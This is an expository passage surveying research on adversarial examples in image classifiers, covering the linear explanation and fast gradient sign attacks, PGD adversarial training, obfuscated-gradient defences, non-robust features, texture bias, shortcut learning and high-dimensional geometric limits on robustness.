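Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea of rare pockets. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear filters. If a unit has weights w and the attacker adds a change η to the image x, the response becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

An attacker who may change each input value by at most ε increases the weighted sum most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative, as with the edge filter earlier. This raises the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

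For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker may change each value by 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range.

| Perturbation | Calculation | Shift in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the weights | 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 | about 23.6 |
| Random signs (typical size) | √150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 | about 0.06 |

If the output is a log-odds score, −10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005. Adding 23.6 to the score raises the probability above 0.99999, while adding 0.06 barely changes it.

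To test the idea on deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes. Backpropagation can calculate it for pixels as easily as for weights. Their fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ J the gradient. The method takes a single straight step, so it should work poorly if the loss curves sharply around each image. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The model did not have to be deep, since a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong.

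This account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that aligns with one network's weights will roughly align with another's. When the deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The account fits fooling images too, because a linear score becomes more extreme as an input moves further from the training data. The deep network gave one of the digits a probability above one half for 98% of images made of random noise, so on MNIST at least, fooling images could be produced without an evolutionary algorithm.

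Deep networks are less linear than the linear explanation of adversarial examples assumes. A network with ReLU units is linear only within limited regions of the space of possible images, and the explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they usually do not. The path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction, so the network was less linear in the adversarial direction, where the explanation requires it to be more linear. Less linear classifiers have also not turned out to be more robust.

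The account also does not explain why training on photographs makes a network sensitive to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. It explains only how thousands of tiny changes to an image add up once the network has that sensitivity.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also added adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The network's error on images made with the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images instead left the error at 86% or more.

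The weakness of this result was that the test used the same one-step method as the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from a definition of what a robust network should achieve:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- **L(θ, x + δ, y)** is the loss of a network with weights θ on the perturbed image x + δ, whose correct label is y.
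- **S** is the set of allowed changes, for example all those that move each value by at most 8/255.
- **max over δ in S** picks the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. This is the attacker's problem.
- **E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎** averages the worst-case loss over images and their labels.
- **min over θ** looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible. This is the defender's problem.

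If the worst-case loss for an image is small, no allowed change can mislead the network, but finding that worst case exactly is usually impractical. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps from a random starting point and, after each step, moves any value outside the allowed range back inside it. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The final losses were very similar, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though the search could still have missed a few points with much higher loss.

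Adversarial training finds such a perturbation for each training image, then updates the weights as if the perturbed image were an ordinary one. The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.3, accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3%.

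Robustness also required larger networks. Very small ones trained against PGD gave every image the same label. Large networks trained only on one-step examples learned to classify those examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, and later networks have done considerably better. The PGD attack has remained useful. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found that it lowered the accuracy of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that answer questions about images.

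### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences of the period seemed to do better than adversarial training, but most soon failed because they had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network receives the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to choose how to change the image. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels over a rounding threshold, and the network will then make the same mistakes as before.

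Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three forms they identified. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence changes the image or the network at random. Exploding and vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, typically because the defence passes the image through a network many times. Athalye and colleagues developed an attack for each form. For instance, an attacker could replace a rounding step with a smooth approximation, or average over many random draws to obtain a usable gradient for a randomised defence.

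One warning sign of hidden gradients is a defence that holds up better against an attacker who knows more. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, while a black-box attacker has to work without its gradients, for example by making adversarial examples on another network. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that a black-box attack succeeding where a white-box attack fails strongly suggests hidden gradients, because adversarial examples exist and the white-box attack has missed them. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network did not show this sign, as its accuracy was 64.2% when the seven-step attack used a separately trained copy and only 50.0% when it used the network itself.

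Researchers later used a list of five signs of gradient obfuscation as a standard check. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can pass the check and still fail against an attack designed to defeat it.

### Robust and non-robust features

Adversarial training reduced the problem but did not explain why ordinary networks have it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the cause lies in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn to use these patterns along with visible ones such as ears and tails. An adversarial perturbation replaces the faint patterns of one category with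 those of another.

They define a feature as a function f that gives each image a number, with an average of zero over all images. The label y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is **useful** if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the number tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is **robust** if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each image.
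- A useful feature is **non-robust** if the attacker can push that average below zero.

An example with two measurements, based on the paper's theoretical model, shows why training would favour a non-robust feature. The first measurement averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its variance is 0.0025, so it is more reliable. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive category scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.2, to −0.1, the score falls to 1 − 4 = −3 and the label changes.

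In this model, adversarial training roughly adds variance to both measurements. With 0.25 added to each, the weights become 0.8 and about 0.4, and the same attack leaves the score positive, at about 0.76, but accuracy on unaltered cases falls from about 99% to 85%. This loss is not inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

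#### A training set that makes ordinary training robust

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. The team could not identify these features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels until both images produced nearly the same activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. It therefore contained the features of the first image that the robust network used, while its other features came from the randomly chosen image and did not help predict the label.

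They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The budgets here limit the length of the whole change, √(Σδ²). A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by about 2.3/255.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
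|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget, even though the new network was not trained on adversarial examples. Hidden gradients are an unlikely explanation, since accuracy levelled off at about 48% even when the team used up to 2,500 steps of PGD. But the network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, so training on the filtered images transferred only part of the robustness.

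#### A training set with labels that look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for a network to learn from. For each training image, the team chose a target category and added a small adversarial perturbation, within a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, to make an ordinary network classify the image as the target. They then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog, so the whole training set would seem mislabelled to a person.

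They made two versions. In one, they chose the target label at random, so an object's visible appearance was almost no help in predicting it. In the other, they always used the next category in the list, so every dog might be labelled a horse. Visible features predicted these new labels very well, but a network that relied on those features would misclassify normal photographs.

They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with their true labels. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad categories.

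| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next category as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%. The networks had learned to recognise real cats from pictures of other things, which only a faint perturbation connected with the label "cat". If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real photographs from them. When the team used a robust network to make the next-category set instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.8%, and the new network mostly learned the shifted labels from the objects' visible features.

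The result also offers a new explanation for transfer, since networks trained on similar data will pick up the same faint patterns. The team trained five architectures on the next-category set. Those that learned most from it were also misled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a human-centred phenomenon. If features are judged by how well they predict labels, a faint pattern is as legitimate as an ear, and it seems wrong only because people do not use it. The team did not test people, but other researchers have since done so. The team's experiments also did not identify the patterns. They could be very fine texture, but the changes to the images are too faint for the experiments to be direct evidence about visible texture.

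### Objections and replies

Several researchers published responses to Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill* in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks, and found that a network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. He argued that some adversarial examples are therefore just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that there may be other causes, but replied that useful non-robust features are enough to keep a network vulnerable unless its training discourages their use. They also counted Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also taught the new network nothing useful.

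Gabriel Goh raised the possibility that the perturbations leak faint traces of robust features, such as the shape of an ear. He found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random-target experiment. It is less likely to explain the next-category experiment, where the network still reached 43.7% accuracy even though the robust features pointed strongly to the wrong answer.

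Goh also criticised the definitions. Combining a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one can produce a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust, though all its usefulness comes from the robust part. The team agreed that their definitions allow this. But they argued that the experiments support a stronger claim than the definitions express, because a network trained on such features would have failed on normal photographs.

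Later critics have questioned how far these patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, not just predict the labels of one data set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) returns to Nakkiran's point and separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. The two kinds may need different remedies, because filtering the training data could remove a misleading pattern but would not necessarily remove a blind spot that matches no pattern in the data.

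## Evidence that networks classify by texture and shortcuts, 2018 to 2020

Ilyas and colleagues studied patterns too faint for people to see, but networks and people may also differ in how they use visible features, such as an elephant's outline and its wrinkled skin. Researchers usually assumed that a network combines edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the parts into the shape of a whole car. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this the shape hypothesis and quote two well-known reviews from 2015 that state it. The hypothesis had experimental support, since visualisations of units in later layers often showed object parts, and Kubilius and colleagues (2016) had concluded from a series of tests that networks learn representations of shape that reflect human perception.

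Other findings did not fit the view that networks recognise objects by shape. For example, networks were poor at recognising sketches, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. Accuracy on ordinary photographs could not show whether networks relied on shape or texture, because a cat's shape and its fur nearly always appear together.

### Silhouettes, glass figurines and scrambled parts

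Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture in five experiments, reported in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, both trained on ImageNet.

The first experiment used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. Its other 31 first choices matched neither. For example, it labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur "hatchet". VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals.

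The next two experiments used photographs of glass figurines, which have unusual surfaces, and outline drawings, which show no surface texture. Neither network's first choice was right for any of the 20 figurine photographs, and VGG-19 had the correct label among its five best guesses for only two. It labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass fox "chain". For the 40 drawings, the five best guesses included the correct label only twice. They included "envelope" for 19 of the drawings, probably because an envelope is also a white area with thin dark lines.

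VGG-19 did better on solid black silhouettes. The right label was among its top five predictions for 20 of 40, so it must have used the contour in some way. But the number fell to 7 when the figures were white on black and to 9 when red on white, although the contours were the same. For a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its predictions included "warplane" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but are not shaped like bears. Based on such errors, Baker and colleagues proposed that networks use short pieces of contour and ignore configural shape, which is the arrangement of an object's parts relative to one another.

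They tested this idea with six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local edges. Ten people saw each scrambled silhouette for one second and named 28% correctly (the article's main text gives 23%, but its results for the six objects average 28%). The same people correctly named 97% of a set of intact silhouettes. VGG-19's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six scrambled objects, and for the shirt it gave "sweatshirt". Scrambling did have some effect on the network, which gave the correct labels 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the silhouettes were intact.

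In the other version, the team kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Ten new participants named 92% of these silhouettes after one second, while VGG-19 got none of them right even with five guesses. Its answers often included poodles and other curly-haired dogs, whose outlines are similarly ragged.

People and the network performed strikingly differently, but the experiments used only six silhouettes, and a black shape on a white page is very different from a training photograph. The experiments also do not show whether the network lacked information about configural shape or had it and did not use it. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this problem but still concluded that networks trained on ImageNet do not represent an object's overall shape at all.

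### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues first tried similar tests with people and four networks. Both groups did well on ordinary and greyscale pictures, but the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was larger on edge drawings. The networks had not been trained on pictures like these, so the unfamiliar style could have caused their errors. The team needed more natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different answers.

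They made these cue-conflict images with style transfer, a method that Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016. To combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, the method first passes both pictures through a trained network. From the cat picture it keeps the activations in a later layer together with their positions, which preserves the layout. From the elephant skin it keeps a number for every pair of feature maps i and j:

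Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

Here Fᵢ(p) is the activation of map i at position p. If one map responds to wrinkles and another to grey, G is large when wrinkles and grey occur in the same places. The sum runs over all positions, so it does not record where they occur together. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble the cat's and its sums resemble those of the elephant skin.

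The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly. The pictures came from 16 categories, including bear, bottle, car, cat, clock, elephant and knife. For manufactured objects, a "texture" was often a picture crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The team made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape with a texture, or 1,280 in total. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

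Ten of the study's 97 participants took part in the main cue-conflict experiment. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise meant to limit feedback in the brain and make the comparison with feedforward networks fairer. Participants then had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. They were asked to choose the category they saw and told, "There is no right or wrong answer".

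The measure of interest was shape bias, the percentage of answers matching the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 match the shape, 600 match the texture and 200 match neither. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600) = 25%. The calculation leaves out answers that match neither, so a network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 920 that match neither would also have a shape bias of 25%.

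| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 (a convolutional network with 50 layers) | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Ten other people who were told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias, so people's preference for shape was not just a result of how they understood the task. Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact than these four also had a texture bias, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs, Open Images.

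Style transfer could have exaggerated the difference, because it defines texture by the features of a convolutional network and may make those features unusually prominent. As a check, Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture pictures, much as Baker's team had done, and showed them to 32 people. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with the style-transfer images, so the exact percentages depend on how the images are made.

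### Classifying photographs from small patches

If networks rely on texture, texture must be enough to classify most of ImageNet. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this by building networks that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters, which limits receptive fields to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The largest covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

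A BagNet scores how strongly each small patch of an image supports each of the 1,000 categories, then averages the scores over all patches. Suppose an image has four patches, which score 6, 2, 0 and 0 for "cat" and 1, 3, 1 and 1 for "dog". The averages are 2 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", so the network classifies the image as "cat", with a probability of about 62% if these are the only two categories. Rearranging the patches would not change the result. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

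With patches 17 pixels wide, the network's five best guesses included the right label for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. This rose to 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide. Because the network averages the evidence from all the patches, Brendel and Bethge could also find the patches that mattered most. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs show anglers holding their catch.

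The accuracy of BagNets shows that small features are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks use them in the same way, so Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary networks for similar behaviour. When they rebuilt photographs from their texture statistics, which scrambled the objects, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. They also covered several parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of covering the parts together equals the sum of the separate effects if the parts are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so they resemble BagNets less than VGG-16 does.

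### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a network might learn to use shape if texture no longer predicted the label. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur might have the brushstrokes of a landscape painting but keep roughly the same outline. They used a different, faster form of style transfer than for the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of one method.

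They used BagNets to check that the new images were harder to classify from small patches. The table gives the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
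| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches had become much less useful, but they still allowed accuracy above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. Training on the new images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet also carried over better to other images. The network trained this way scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet started with weights already learned from ImageNet.

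A network trained on both sets of images, and then further on ordinary photographs, classified 76.7% of ImageNet images correctly on its first guess, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. It also located objects better, scoring 75.1 on a standard detection measure, compared with 70.7.

A strong shape bias was not enough to make a network robust to corruption in general, despite the paper's subtitle, "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". In the team's own tests with noise, altered contrast and other distortions, the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet outperformed the ordinary one on everything except blur, and came close to human accuracy. But on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. It handled noise better, but it handled changes in brightness and JPEG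 compression much worse. The score improved only when the network was trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, which lowered it to 69.3.

### What strengthens or weakens the bias

Training on painted photographs is an unnatural way to reduce texture bias, and children learn to recognise objects by shape without it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, investigated which parts of ordinary training cause the bias. They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small Ss. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to learn the large letters. This counts against Kayyam's claim that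 convolutional networks will favour texture whatever data they learn from.

The largest effects came from data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety. The standard method crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat photograph may contain only fur, but its label is still "cat", so fur becomes a more dependable clue than the outline. Training on the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

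Hermann and colleagues also altered the colours of half the training images, blurred them or added noise, with effects similar to those of varying light and distance in everyday life. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
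| Colour changes added | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network also recognised more sketches than the standard one (30.5% compared with 22.4%). But more than a third of its answers to cue-conflict images matched neither the shape nor the texture, which the shape bias does not measure.

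Changing the training objective had a smaller effect. Training networks to predict how far a picture had been rotated, which requires no object labels, raised AlexNet's shape bias from 29.8% to 47.0% and ResNet-50's from 21.9% to 32.3%. Another method without labels, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of one photograph. Shape bias was 37.0% with SimCLR but 40.4% with ordinary labelled training on the same alterations, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

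Architecture made less difference than the training images. Among 16 networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, but all still favoured texture. Replacing convolution with local attention changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the ventral stream and predict its responses, had a shape bias of only 20.3%, so a network can predict neural responses well and still strongly favour texture.

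Hermann and colleagues then examined the internal representations of networks that favoured texture. They froze the weights of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the activations of the last convolutional layer. It identified the shape for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6%, while chance was 6.25%. In ResNet-50, the figures at a similar stage were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to decode from later layers, which suggests that the networks had information about shape but lost much of it before classifying the image.

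This finding weakens Baker's conclusion that networks do not represent overall shape at all, but does not refute it. A linear classifier could recognise a teapot from the curve of its spout without information about where the spout is relative to the handle. It would then be using the local pieces of contour that Baker and colleagues thought the networks relied on.

The texture result is now in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed cues one at a time instead of putting them in conflict, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Many later models have a much higher shape bias than the networks of 2018.

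### Shortcut learning

A network that classifies by fur or by a small piece of contour is using a feature that worked on its training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning have this cause. Their example was a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to tell them apart by position instead of appearance, so it did very well on new images that followed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in the other positions.

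At least three rules would have worked for the training images: using the shape, using the position, or counting white pixels, since the stars were larger than the moons. All three rules also give the right answers on new images from the same source, so testing on those images cannot show which rule a network has learned. A test has to separate shape from the other clues, for example by changing the positions or sizes. Researchers usually test networks on a randomly chosen part of the same collection as the training images, so they can easily miss a shortcut.

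Training cannot distinguish the rules either, because the loss does not depend on which features a network uses. Training also has little effect once a network has found one good clue. If p is the probability the network gives the correct label, the slope of the usual loss, −ln p, with respect to that label's score is p − 1. For a photograph of a cow on grass, the slope is −0.9 when p is 0.1, so training changes the weights substantially. If the network then learns to use the grass and p rises to 0.99, the slope is only −0.01, and the photograph has very little effect on the weights, even if the network has learned nothing about the shape of cows.

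A network that relies on grass to recognise cows will have a large loss on photographs of cows on beaches, but its average loss can stay low if those photographs are rare. A larger collection will not help much if it contains the same proportion of cows on grass. A network's design partly determines which clue it learns first. The network that classified stars and moons by position had separate weights for every position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut.

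Texture is a less obvious shortcut than grass or position because fur is part of a cat, but it is a mistake to treat texture as sufficient to identify the animal. Geirhos and colleagues also regard adversarial examples as partly a result of shortcut learning, since Ilyas and colleagues had shown that faint patterns can predict labels well.

A shortcut can make a medical network look more accurate than it is. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability was 0.931 for new scans from the same two institutions, but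 only 0.815 for scans from Indiana University's hospital system.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), so a scan's source was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the scans by institution alone gave a score of 0.861. A network could easily have learned to do this, since Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from each institution. When they tested the pneumonia network on each institution separately, so that the source could not help, its score fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

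The Indiana result is less certain on its own, because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia and the hospitals differed in other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, drawing equal numbers of scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. Making pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other improved the network's score on new scans from the same mixture, but not on the scans from Indiana.

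## Mathematical arguments for and against a limit on robustness, 2018 to 2023

Adversarial examples were harder to remove than a known shortcut in a hospital's X-rays, which the hospital can address by balancing its training data. So many defences had failed by 2018 that some researchers began to suspect that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples, and they published proofs that this is true under certain conditions. Some of the proofs rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Others derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness, or show that robustness can require unrealistic amounts of data or computation. The main question is whether photographs satisfy the proofs' assumptions.

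### Why errors are close by in many dimensions

An image with n pixel values is a point in a space with n dimensions, and the images that a network gets wrong form a region of that space. According to the geometric argument, when n is large, nearly every point lies close to any error region that is not extremely small.

The calculation is simplest for a Gaussian distribution in which each value varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose n = 150,528, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the network gets 1% of points wrong.

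1. Suppose the errors are all the points whose first value is above 2.33. A normally distributed value is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so this region has the right size.
2. Raising a point's first value moves it towards the region. If the first value is already above 0, a change of 2.33 is enough, and this is true of half of all points.
3. The errors could form a region of another shape, but this would not help. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no region of the same size has fewer points near it than one with a flat boundary. At least half of all points therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, whatever the network.
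4. A typical point is √150,528, or about 388, from the centre. A change of 2.33 is about 0.6% of that length.

The distance of 2.33 does not depend on the number of dimensions, but a typical point lies farther from the centre in higher dimensions. In three dimensions it would be only about 1.7 from the centre, so a change of 2.33 would be larger than that distance.

| Share of points the network gets wrong | Distance within which at least half of all points have an error | Distance as a share of a typical point's length |
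|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.33% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.80% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 1.2% |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance. The limit does not apply to a network that makes no errors.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar result for points on a sphere and tested it on an artificial task. Their networks had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that could move points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a randomly chosen point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.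 Where the networks made enough errors to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that the theorem allows.

A simpler network, better suited to the task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training points, so it had no adversarial examples. After training on only a million points, the same kind of network had a boundary that was wrong in 325 of the 500 directions, but it again made no mistakes on 20 million random points, so ordinary testing would have missed the fault.

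Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but random noise added to them can. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to noisy copies of photographs. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At least half of the copies must then lie within a distance of 0.23 of an image that the network mislabels, although a typical copy is about 5.5 from the original photograph. The five networks tested were already close to this limit, so they could become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer mistakes on them.

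The result therefore links robustness to noise with robustness to adversarial perturbation, two properties that researchers usually measure separately. The limit again depends on the error rate, and the proof does not rule out a network with a lower error rate.
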